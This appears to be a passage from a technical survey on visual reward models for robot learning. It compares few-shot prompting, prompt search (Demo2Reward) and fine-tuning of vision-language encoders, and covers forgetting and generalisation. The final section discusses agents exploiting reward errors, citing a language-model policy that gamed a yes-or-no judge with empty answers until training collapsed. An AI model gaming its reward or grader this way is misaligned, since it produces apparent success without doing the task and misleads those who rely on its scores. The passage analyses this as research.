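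Part of this gain probably doesn't depend on in-domain information. Videos of people doing the same task also helped, and so did demonstrations of a different task, though less. Ma and colleagues point out that any example shows the model the expected format and the general idea of progress.

Later tests found smaller and less reliable gains. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with zero and two examples, on 50 episodes from each of four robot datasets. The table shows the average VOC over the four datasets for six of the models.

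| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Two examples raised the VOC in 35 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 16. On an electronics assembly task that requires sub-millimetre precision, models without examples did no better than chance, and many still scored only 0.1 to 0.3 with two examples. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make better use of examples.

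In *VITA* (2025), Ziakas and Russo tested GVL on 287 pick-and-place videos and found no gain from one example. Its VOC was 0.269 without the example and 0.252 with it. A small recurrent network on top of frozen CLIP embeddings reached 0.773, but it was trained on 2,986 demonstrations. It also read the frames in order, so it could do well partly by counting steps.

VOC can also serve as a rough success detector, since the model should order the frames of a failed attempt less accurately. Ma and colleagues counted a simulated attempt as a success if its VOC exceeded 0.5. Giving the model one example raised precision from 0.71 to 0.85, while recall, the share of successes detected, stayed about the same (0.71 and 0.70). The gain in precision matters more for a reward than the rise in VOC on demonstrations, because it means fewer failures earn a reward.

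Later papers apply these ideas by training the model. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a VLM to put shuffled frames of expert videos in order, and *VICTR* (2026) trains a model to estimate progress with a full demonstration in its context. Removing the demonstration from *VICTR*'s context substantially lowered the correlation between its estimates and human judgements of progress. The mixed results for ordinary VLMs may therefore arise because they were not trained to use demonstrations, rather than because the demonstrations lack useful information.

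### Searching for a better instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations to rewrite the task instruction for a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL. The model takes five frames from an attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. With the original instruction, it often outputs 1 when the robot has only picked up the object it is supposed to place. In one test, an agent trained on these outputs collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

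The search needs 3 demonstrations in simulation or 10 on the real robot, with a person marking the frames in which the task is complete. It then runs through these steps:

1. Cut each demonstration into prefixes: the first frame, the first two frames, and so on to the end. Three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips, each labelled by whether the task is complete in its last frame.
2. Ask the model to judge the clips using the current instruction.
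3. Show a second VLM the instruction, the error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and ask it to write a better instruction.
4. Judge the clips again with the new instruction, and keep it if the score improves.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds.

The whole search runs ten times, five times with each of two VLMs as the writer, and the best instruction wins. The score is

score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

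The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the model judges unfinished, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it judges finished. Because TPR has a small weight, a change of one percentage point in TNR counts as much as a change from 0 to 100% in TPR.

For placing a can in its container, the original instruction had a TNR of 73.9% and a TPR of 100%, so it scored 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The final one had a TNR of 100% and a TPR of 68.8%, for a score of about 1.007. But an instruction that made the model always answer 0 would score 1, which is higher than any instruction with a TNR below 99%, even one with a TPR of 100%. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovered once it had reached such an instruction, so they repeat the search from different starting points.

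The table shows the rates before and after the search for four simulated tasks.

| Task | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Placing a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

False positives were the main problem for only one of the four, the can. For the round nut and the stick, the original instruction missed nearly all successes, and the search helped mainly by finding some of them. For the square nut, the search eliminated a 1.4% false positive rate but also lost most of the true positives. The preprint's abstract describes the method as "preserving true positives", but Gumbsch and colleagues changed this in the conference version to "retaining sufficient true positives", which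 fits the table better.

The zeros are also optimistic because the search chose among about a thousand instructions using the same clips that produced these rates. The clips come from only three demonstrations, and neighbouring prefixes are almost identical. Like *RoboReward*'s shortened videos, the clips can't include a near miss such as the drawer left ajar.

### Did the policies improve?

Training a policy is a better test because the agent produces attempts that were not part of the search. In Meta-World, Gumbsch and colleagues trained agents on four tasks with ten runs each, using the VLM to generate one reward at the end of each episode. The new instructions raised success by up to 40% over the original ones. When the task was pushing a mug under a coffee machine, these agents succeeded almost as often as agents trained on the simulator's true reward, whose success rates peaked at about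 60% to 80% across the tasks. The method also improved results on both RoboMimic tasks, the can and the square nut, which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that missed successes do little harm if false positives are rare.

On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, agents trained with the new instruction did about as well as those trained with a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This is one task with three runs, but it shows the gain isn't limited to simulation.

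The other reward models did badly in Meta-World. RoboCLIP and *RoboReward* had no meaningful success, while GVL and the untuned detector solved some tasks some of the time. These results apply to the particular versions tested. GVL, for example, ran on an open 32-billion-parameter model with five frames per attempt, instead of Gemini with 30. Results for such baselines can also differ between studies. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) tested RoboCLIP with text goals only, which RoboCLIP's developers had found weaker than video goals. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later used the *RL-VLM-F* code and got better results from both RoboCLIP and CLIP.

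In a more informative comparison, Gumbsch and colleagues kept the success detector the same and added a demonstration video to its prompt. On both tasks tested, the resulting policy was worse than with no example. They suspect that longer prompts make the job harder for the model. A larger VLM didn't help much. Demonstrations were still useful with this model for choosing an instruction.

### Costs compared with tuning the weights

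| Method | In-domain data per task | Work for each reward | How to undo it | What can overfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | 1 video | Encode one video per episode | Use another video | The goal, to one demonstrator's movements |
| GVL | 0 to 5 videos with percentages | Read up to 150 example images as well as the attempt | Remove the examples | The estimates, to the pace and camera view of the examples |
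| Demo2Reward | 3 to 10 demonstrations with success labels | One short answer from a VLM | Restore the old instruction | The wording, to details of the scene |
| Tuning the weights | About 5 to 50 demonstrations, or labels | Same as before tuning | Reload the old weights | The features the model extracts from any image |

Leaving the weights unchanged doesn't always save computing. GVL needs no training, but it must reprocess its examples for every attempt unless the system stores the intermediate results. Demo2Reward does its extra computing in advance. With 300 clips, 100 rounds and ten searches, it can require up to 300,000 VLM judgements before the robot starts to practise. After that, each reward takes about as much computing as it would with the original instruction.

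Fine-tuning can also be undone if the user keeps a copy of the original weights. The practical advantage of prompts is that one model can judge many tasks at once, each with its own instruction or examples, and a mistake in one prompt doesn't affect the other tasks. LoRA offers some of this advantage, since each task can have its own added weights.

A prompt can also memorise less than a network with millions of adjustable weights, and a person can read it, which helps when the search finds something strange. For the mug task, one instruction required a green dot near the coffee machine's spout, probably the simulator's marker for the target position. An instruction for closing a box required the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which is not part of the task. Another instruction described a blue stick as red.

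### Is a frozen model with a fitted prompt still general?

The new instruction makes the reward less general, even though the model is unchanged, because a reward function consists of both the model and its prompt. With a prompt that requires a green dot, the reward function would reject every success in a kitchen that doesn't have one. The original instruction, "Push a mug under a coffee machine", gave a less accurate reward in the simulator but would make sense in any kitchen.

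Gumbsch and colleagues argue that the odd descriptions match how the VLM perceives the scene, and the policy results partly support this. In each of two tasks, three different instructions led to similar success, including the one that required a lifted box. But this also means the wording is a poor guide to what the model responds to. In the real-robot task, the instruction found by the search rejects any state in which the gripper is still holding the lid. The hand-written test doesn't require the robot to let go, only to move the gripper to the right position over the pot. The reward nevertheless worked about as well as the test. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a related risk for rewards based on generated task steps. If the steps are wrong, the model can give a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

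Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit if visual conditions change between recording the demonstrations and training the policy. They suggest using several camera views or penalising instructions that differ greatly from the original. Their robustness tests varied the learning algorithm and the instruction but not the scene, so the size of this risk is unknown. GVL's examples may carry over better, because demonstrations from people and from other tasks also helped. It makes sense to assume that fitted instructions need a new search when the camera or room changes.

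### Would the demonstrations do more good in the policy?

The same recordings can train the policy directly through behaviour cloning, which is simpler than building a reward and then training the policy on it. However, cloning needs the robot's actions as well as images. RoboCLIP and GVL can use videos of people, which contain no robot actions and so are more naturally used for a reward.

When a demonstration includes actions, using it to train the policy can help a great deal. On harder Meta-World tasks, such as opening a tap, robots trained with RoboCLIP's reward often reached the object but did not finish the task. Sontakke and colleagues then fine-tuned these policies on one robot demonstration with actions, which raised the task reward by about 200% and turned partial successes into complete ones. They call the result competitive with FISH, an imitation method that needs about a minute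 of demonstrations.

In the most direct comparison with cloning, Ma and colleagues trained policies on successful demonstrations from a real two-armed robot, once by ordinary cloning and once with extra weight on actions that GVL scored as making progress. The weight was exp(τ × (v_next − v_now)), where v is the estimated progress and τ sets how strongly a change in v affects the weight. GVL's prompt contained one example. The table gives successes out of ten trials, with partial credit on some tasks.

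| Task | VOC | Cloning | Weighted by GVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| Folding a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Closing a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Putting a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 |
| Handing over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Removing gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 |

Over all seven tasks, weighting raised the average only from 54% to 57%. On the five tasks with a VOC above 0.4, it rose from 49% to 63%, while on the other two it fell from 65% to 43%. Ma and colleagues explain that the overhead camera didn't show enough detail on those two tasks. Ten trials per task are too few to trust any single task's result, but the pattern suggests checking the VOC on a few demonstrations first and using plain cloning if it is low.

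Demo2Reward uses demonstrations to train the policy as well as to improve the reward. One of its learning algorithms starts with a policy cloned from the demonstrations, and the other draws half of every training batch from them. The comparison agents with the original instruction had the same help, so the gain came from also using the demonstrations for the reward. Gumbsch and colleagues don't report how well the cloned policy performed alone, so it's unclear whether practising with the reward was worth the robot's time on tasks where cloning already works.

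## Does fine-tuning cost the encoder its generality?

Fine-tuning can make an encoder less general, but this isn't inevitable. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes them worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, and small changes to the procedure can prevent this. There is less evidence on robot rewards, and it is mixed.

Generality here means the quality of the reward on tasks, objects, scenes, cameras and wordings that don't appear in the tuning data. Tuning may make the encoder forget something, so that its reward in these cases is worse than before. Or it may improve the reward only in the tuned setting and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

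Suppose that before fine-tuning, a reward scores success above failure in 65% of test pairs, for both drawers and cupboards, and that fine-tuning on drawers raises the drawer figure to 95%. If the cupboard figure stays at 65%, the improvement hasn't transferred to cupboards. If it drops to 55%, the encoder has forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining. Both cases leave a large gap between drawers and cupboards, so testing only the fine-tuned encoder can't distinguish them.

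### How tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe one way the loss comes about. Their model has a feature extractor B, which comes from pretraining, and a head v, which turns the features into a prediction. The head is new, so it starts at zero or at random values, and ordinary fine-tuning trains both parts at once. For an input x the prediction is v · Bx, and a training step changes the extractor in proportion to

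error × v xᵀ

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the step leaves Bu unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions present in the tuning data, and the head then fits the changed features.

An example with two inputs shows the effect. The inputs are how far a drawer and a cupboard door have closed, each from 0 to 1. The pretrained feature is b₁ × drawer + b₂ × cupboard, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so both count as the same kind of progress. The correct reward for shutting either one is 2, which requires a head of v = 2. The tuning data contain only drawers.

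| Training | v | b₁ | b₂ | Shut drawer | Shut cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both at once, from v = 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When only the head trains, fitting the drawers raises v to 2, and the cupboard gets the right score without appearing in the data. When the encoder trains too, v and b₁ rise together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so v is only 1.25 when training stops at v × b₁ = 2. The cupboard's feature hasn't changed, so a shut cupboard scores the same as a drawer that is about 62% closed. Stopping earlier wouldn't have helped, because v was lower at every earlier step.

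Real networks share their weights across all inputs, so fine-tuning also changes the features of unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved when they fine-tuned a network on animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Familiar features moved farther, which agrees with the theory, but unfamiliar ones moved almost 90% as far, so the linear case explains only part of what happens.

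The predicted loss of accuracy did appear. On new images like the tuning data (in-distribution), full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% over six datasets, and training only the head averaged 82.9%. On images unlike the tuning data (out-of-distribution), fine-tuning averaged 59.3% over ten tests and head-only training 66.2%. The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and head-only training 79.7%. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the out-of-distribution images, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training.

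The effect reversed in two cases. Fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar animals when the pretrained encoder was weaker (71% against 66%), and when the test set was a near copy of the tuning set (92.3% against 82.7%). A robot whose camera and room never change is close to the near-copy case, unless its owner wants to specify new tasks later.

The smallest of these training sets had about 20,000 images. Five demonstrations cover much less, so even the same drawer in another position may fall outside the data.

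### Does the explanation apply to reward encoders?

The linear argument depends on a new head, and many rewards don't have one. When the reward compares an image embedding with a goal embedding, the goal embedding acts as the head and starts from its pretrained value. The success classifiers in PAKT and LAMP have new heads, but their encoders stay frozen, so training can't distort the features. The explanation fits best when a method both adds a new head and trains the encoder.

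A good starting head doesn't remove the risk, however. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and started the classifier from CLIP's own embeddings of the class names. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet but fell from 73.4% to 68.6% over five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual scenes. The drop shows forgetting, not only a failure to extend the ImageNet gains to other images.

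Tests in the setting used for fine-tuning can also miss the loss of generality. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the other test sets. Someone who checks a tuned reward only on recordings from their own robot could easily pick the less general version.

### Remedies from image classification

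Training the head first reduces the mismatch before the encoder starts to change. In the cupboard example, the error is already zero when joint training begins, so neither the head nor the encoder changes. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this two-stage procedure raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 59.3% to 68.9% and in-distribution accuracy slightly, to 85.7%. On the animal photographs, the features moved roughly a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

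Another remedy is to average the old and new weights after tuning. Wortsman and colleagues call their version WiSE-FT. If θ₀ holds the pretrained weights and θ₁ the tuned ones, the final model uses

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

With α = 0.5, the averaged CLIP scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five related sets, higher than both the untouched and the tuned model in each case. Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single model. Averaging usually fails for two networks that started from different random weights, but it seems to work here because the tuned model started from the untouched one.

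A user with few demonstrations has little data for choosing α. Wortsman and colleagues found that 0.5 was close to the best value in a range of experiments, and *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) also uses it as the default.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss instead. Its method, FLYP, turns each class label into a sentence and continues training CLIP with its pretraining loss. The table shows accuracy for a smaller CLIP model tuned on ImageNet. The number after the slash is the average over the same five related sets.

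| Tuning method | As tuned | After averaging with the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% / 58.7% | – |
| Head only | 79.9% / 57.2% | 80.0% / 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% / 54.8% | 82.5% / 61.3% |
| Head first | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.1% / 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% / 60.2% | 82.9% / 63.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning is the only method that loses much accuracy on the related sets, and averaging alone turns its 3.9-point loss into a 2.6-point gain. Using a better fine-tuning procedure before averaging adds comparatively little.

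FLYP also helped with very few labels. With four labelled images per class, it reached 66.9% at spotting tumours in tissue images, compared with 63.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 56.5% for CLIP without fine-tuning, though results varied by about 5 points between runs. On a second task, judging the sentiment of sentences shown as images, FLYP scored 61.3%, ordinary fine-tuning 61.1% and CLIP without fine-tuning 60.5%. Both tests used new images of the same sort as the training images, so they measure how well the model learned the task, not whether it kept its generality. On ImageNet with four images per class, FLYP beat head-first training by 1.5 points on the related sets when both used averaging.

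It is unclear why the original loss works so well. Goyal and colleagues got worse results when they replaced it with cross-entropy but kept the sentences and still trained both encoders. CLIP's loss pushes an image away from another image's sentence even when both images belong to the same class. When the researchers corrected this apparent flaw, accuracy on the tissue images fell by 1.3 points.

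Reusing the pretraining loss makes sense for a reward if that loss trains the encoder to order frames by progress, as LIV's does. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned with CLIP's own loss, the earlier frames of demonstrations ended up out of order. FLYP's classifiers judge one image at a time, so they never have to put unfinished states in order.

Low-rank tuning, such as LoRA, limits how much the model can change. It trains two thin matrices, P and Q, for each weight matrix W, and the layer uses W + PQ. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Prompt tuning trains even fewer numbers, in the form of a few vectors placed before the text input. With both methods, removing the added numbers restores the original model exactly.

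Kumar and colleagues cite growing evidence that such light methods do better on unfamiliar data. But a small change can still distort features, and the whole distortion in the cupboard example has rank one. Robometer's result, described earlier, was that LoRA worked about as well as training the whole model, but it measured how well the model fit a new dataset and doesn't show how much of the old ability survived.

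*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) applies weight averaging, previously used on image classifiers, to robots. It averages the weights of a general robot policy from before and after fine-tuning on a new task. In simulated and real experiments, the averaged policy beat both the original and the fine-tuned policy on unfamiliar variations of the new task, and it kept its abilities on other tasks. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining data. These results are encouraging for reward functions, but the evidence is indirect. A policy chooses actions, while a reward function has to rank states, including near misses that a good policy would seldom reach.

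### Success detectors on new tasks and cameras

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, tested how well a tuned success detector generalises. They started with a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, an early generative VLM, and tuned its vision layers while keeping its language layers frozen. Their method, SuccessVQA, shows the model a short clip and asks whether the agent completed the task. They compared the tuned model with smaller, specialised detectors that other teams had designed for each setting.

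One setting was a simulated house, with 546,887 recorded attempts for training. The table shows balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Human raters reach only about 88% because they sometimes disagree.

| Test in the simulated house | Specialised detector | Tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, known tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

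The specialised detector was useless on new tasks, and Flamingo was only somewhat better than chance. However, Flamingo was also near chance in this house before tuning, so it had no useful ability there to forget. Its drop from 83% to 59% means that what it learned from tuning extended poorly to new tasks, though the tuned model probably still did better on them than the untuned one.

The other setting was a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears of three sizes. The detectors learned from 101,789 demonstrations filmed by a front camera. The results below are averages over the six tasks.

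| Test on the real robot | Specialised detectors | Tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and scene | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Back camera | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 87.6% | 88.8% |

The specialised detectors did better than Flamingo under the training conditions but much worse from the back camera, where three of the six fell almost to chance. Their score under the training conditions is inflated, since most of the test episodes were also used for training. With extra objects in the scene, the two approaches nearly tied overall, but Flamingo averaged 94.1% for inserting gears, against 81.9% for the specialised detectors, and 83.6% against 93.3% for removing them. Du and colleagues suspect that Flamingo was weaker at removal because the training data contained five times as much insertion as removal.

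The benefits of broad pretraining can therefore survive extensive fine-tuning well enough to help with a new camera. But the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because Flamingo also reads several frames at once and learned all six tasks together, while each specialised detector judged single frames for one task. The difference in accuracy on the original camera also mattered little for training a policy. Du and colleagues used behaviour cloning on only the episodes that a detector had labelled successful, and the policy for inserting the large gear succeeded in 30% of trials with Flamingo's labels and 33% with the specialised detector's.

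A third experiment, on everyday videos from Ego4D, shows why overfitting and forgetting need separate tests. Fine-tuned Flamingo overfit severely, scoring 99% on its training clips and 62% on new videos. Tuning still helped, because the original model scored 50% on the new videos, or 52% with four examples in its prompt.

Flamingo's weak starting point also limits what these results imply for current models. Newer generative VLMs recognise success fairly well without tuning, so fine-tuning could do them more harm. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that the better the pretrained features are, the more freezing them outperforms fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data.

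### Learning kinds of failure instead of a single boundary

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from RoboFuME's, designed *Adapt2Reward* to learn a reward from failures as well as successes without tying it to one scene. They started from Singularity, a video-language model pretrained on 17 million examples, and tuned it on simulated robot videos and human videos from Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of basic actions. The robot data consisted of 280 successes and 280 failures per task, well beyond few-shot adaptation.

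Yang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy on the similarity between a video and its instruction, the obvious way to use the failures, overfits when the robot videos are few and come from one scene. The model can lower the loss by giving high scores to whatever resembles the training successes and low scores to everything else, including successes in a new room. The formula may add to the problem because it applies a sigmoid to the cosine similarity. This limits the predicted probability to between 0.27 and 0.73, so the loss keeps pushing training successes towards their instruction long after they have separated from the failures.

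Adapt2Reward instead gives different kinds of failure their own descriptions:

1. After each pass through the data, a clustering algorithm sorts the failure videos of each task into three groups by the direction of their embeddings.
2. Each group gets a failure prompt, a pair of learned vectors placed before the words of the instruction.
3. The frozen text encoder turns each prompt and instruction into an embedding, which stands for one way of failing at the task.
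4. Training pulls each failure video towards its own failure embedding and away from the others and from the plain instruction.
5. Successful videos move towards the plain instruction and away from the failure embeddings. A further loss brings human and robot videos of the same task together.

For step 4, let v be the video's embedding, t the plain instruction's, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the failure embeddings, with fₖ the one for the video's own group. The loss is

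failure loss = −log( exp(v · fₖ / τ) / (exp(v · t / τ) + Σⱼ exp(v · fⱼ / τ)) )

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar embeddings. For closing a drawer, one group contained robots that moved about without touching it. Another contained robots that closed it and then opened it again, and the last contained robots that lined up with the drawer but didn't finish closing it. The last group is the nearest to the drawer left ajar.

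Yang and colleagues hope that similar tasks fail in similar ways. But each failure prompt is tied to a particular training task, so a new task has none. Any benefit for a new task must come from the video encoder, which has learned to detect differences such as an unfinished movement.

### How well did Adapt2Reward carry over?

Yang and colleagues tuned the reward on four tasks in one simulated scene, then tested it after changing the colours, the camera and the arrangement of objects. A planner used a video predictor to predict the outcomes of 300 random action sequences, then carried out the one with the highest reward. Average success was about 68%, over 28% better than the next best method. However, the video predictor had trained on 10,000 episodes from each scene, including the altered ones, so only the reward was used in scenes it had not been tuned on.

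To test on four new tasks, they tuned on robot videos of three other tasks and added human videos of varying numbers of tasks. DVD, one of the comparison methods, is a reward model that judges whether two videos show the same task.

| Tuning data | DVD | Tuned LIV | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos only | 19.0% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| With 3 human tasks | 28.3% | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| With 6 human tasks | 31.9% | 38.8% | 69.3% |
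| With 9 human tasks | 40.1% | 39.0% | 67.0% |

Random actions succeeded 15.3% of the time, and Concept2Robot, a reward from a classifier trained only on human videos, reached 33.8%. When tuned on robot videos alone, all three rewards did worse than Concept2Robot on new tasks. Adding human videos to the tuning data improved their success on new tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that these videos reduce overfitting and help the model keep what it learned from people. A user with a few demonstrations could also add human videos, if suitable ones are available.

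Several details make the 69.3% less impressive. DVD and LIV received no failure data, so part of the lead comes from the data rather than the method. The paper also describes the base model as already tuned on Something-Something V2, which shows people closing and pushing things, so the test tasks may have been new only as robot tasks. Success on new tasks also depended on the length of the failure prompts: it was 60.8% with one learned vector, 69.3% with two and 63.3% with four, and the length was chosen using these same tests.

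The ablations still support the main idea. Failure prompts generalised better than either applying cross-entropy to the same failures or leaving them out. On one new task, the cross-entropy version gave high rewards to failed attempts. Combining failures from random movement with near-successes worked better than either source alone. Performance in changed scenes was much lower with 100 robot videos than with 560, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it little, so the method may not suit someone with only a handful of recordings.

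Results from a second simulator were less even. Agents there learned through reinforcement learning, using a reward tuned on 12 tasks with 500 successes and 500 failures each. Moving the camera lowered Adapt2Reward's scores by at most 12 points on four tasks. Adding distracting objects lowered them by 20 points for pushing a box sideways and 32 for pushing a box onto a book, but caused no such drop on two other tasks. Concept2Robot's scores fell by 19 to 54 points in the same test, so Adapt2Reward was more robust to distracting objects but still vulnerable to them.

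### The case for leaving the encoder frozen

In *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023) compare encoders by freezing each one and training separate heads on top. Their own encoder, Voltron, learns from captioned videos of people by filling in hidden parts of the images. They evaluate it on problems that include choosing where to grasp an object, following instructions on a real robot, and scoring how well a video matches a stated intention, which is close to a reward. Freezing lets one encoder serve all of these, and training for one problem can't damage the features that another depends on. It also protects the features from overfitting, a serious danger when millions of weights are trained on only a few demonstrations.

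Even a frozen encoder has uneven strengths. Karamcheti and colleagues found that R3M did well on language problems and failed at predicting grasps, while an encoder trained only to reconstruct images had the opposite strengths. Training Voltron to generate captions was necessary for good intention scores but hurt performance on some control tasks. Fixed weights don't guarantee a general reward either. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction fitted to one scene can overfit when visual conditions change.

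The case for freezing is also weaker when a general reward already fails in the target scene, because it has little generality to lose there. Planning with untouched LIV almost never succeeded in the simulated kitchen, so even a large relative loss would hardly matter. Results for image classifiers are similar. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, untouched CLIP scored only 11.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Goyal and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on photographs from other cameras raised this to 35.0. The losses from fine-tuning were on the ImageNet test sets, where CLIP was already strong.

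The reply is convincing for a robot that will do a few fixed tasks in one place. It is weaker for an owner who wants to set new tasks by typing a sentence, because the encoder may work well on some of those tasks before tuning and worse afterwards. Keeping a copy of the old weights partly solves this, since the robot can use the tuned reward for the tuned tasks and the old one for the rest. Someone still has to decide which reward to use for a task that only partly resembles the tuned ones.

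### Before-and-after tests on rewards

The most direct test of forgetting would score the encoder on its original tasks before and after tuning. Adapt2Reward reports no such test on its human videos, and the main experiments of Du and colleagues don't retest Flamingo on the image and video questions it could answer before tuning. Both papers' results measure how far the new learning extends, but show little about what the models forgot.

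Zhang and colleagues came closer with LIV, testing it on robot tasks outside the tuning data both before and after tuning. The reward improved in simulation but got worse on the real robot. That decline counts as forgetting even though LIV wasn't originally trained on those tasks. The real tasks were further from the tuning tasks than the simulated ones were. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning hurts performance when the test data are far from the tuning data, though the simulated and real experiments also differed in robot and camera.

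Chen's success detector shows that a strong model can stay accurate on new tasks. But this took more than 50,000 episodes, which were far more varied than the 75 real demonstrations Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune LIV.

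## Does the agent exploit the errors of a reward tuned on few examples?

Agents exploit errors in learned visual rewards, both in simulation and on real robots. Tuning on few examples probably leaves more errors for them to exploit, but there is very little direct evidence on this.

### Why a good test score can mislead

A test set is fixed, as are the recordings used in retrieval tests, but training the agent makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, including failures that the reward scores too high. An error that affects one test image in a thousand can therefore affect most episodes.

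Searching also picks out the largest errors. Suppose the scores of failures have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a real success scores 0.3 above the average failure. Among 100 failures, the largest error is about 0.25 on average, so the success usually still scores highest. Among 1,000 failures, it is about 0.32, and the best-scoring failure usually scores higher than the success. The reward is equally accurate in both cases, but the agent has searched more states in the second.

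In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 works on judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's errors average out when it filters a fixed set of recordings, but that one rare region of wrong scores can make it unusable as a training reward. They add that a reported accuracy holds only for the kind of recording used in the test, citing a success detector whose accuracy differed by eight points between real and model-generated videos.

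Some errors are harmless because the agent never encounters them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for language models, notes that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the trigger. In one case the review lists, the policy found false positives in a yes-or-no judge, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of those false positives, and few people would think to include one in a test set.

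### Frozen and tuned rewards make different errors

The errors of a frozen encoder tend to be coarse and spread over many states. R3M without fine-tuning, for instance, rewards almost any visible change in the kitchen. Tuning should make errors small near the demonstrations, where the loss penalises them, but it does little to control the reward elsewhere.

Suppose a linear head scores an embedding with 1,024 entries, and the embeddings of images from a few demonstrations vary along only 100 directions. As in Kumar and colleagues' analysis, training leaves the weights in the other 924 directions near their starting values, which nobody chose for this task. During its own attempts, the robot can easily move the embedding in those directions, for example by knocking an object over or hiding the drawer behind its arm.

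Researchers have measured only parts of this contrast. The coarse errors of frozen encoders are well documented. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, tuned LIV did better in simulation and worse on a real robot. These results don't show how errors grow with distance from the demonstrations, or how often an agent finds them.

The planning experiments with LIV come closest to testing this. Searching harder for plans lowered success with untuned CLIP but not with tuned LIV, which suggests that tuning can remove exploitable errors. However, LIV was tuned on 50,000 varied episodes, and the result could be quite different with five clean demonstrations.

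### When successes are rare

A detector with a low false positive rate can still give most of its rewards to failures. An untrained policy that succeeds in 1 episode in 200 would produce 50 successes and 9,950 failures in 10,000 episodes.

| Detector | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Chance that a rewarded episode is a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true positives, 5% false positives | 45 | about 498 | 8.3% |
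| 70% true positives, 0.5% false positives | 35 | about 50 | 41% |

The first detector has higher balanced accuracy (92.5% vs. 84.8%), but the second gives the agent much cleaner rewards. RoboFuME's low precision at covering a cube shows that this problem occurs in practice.

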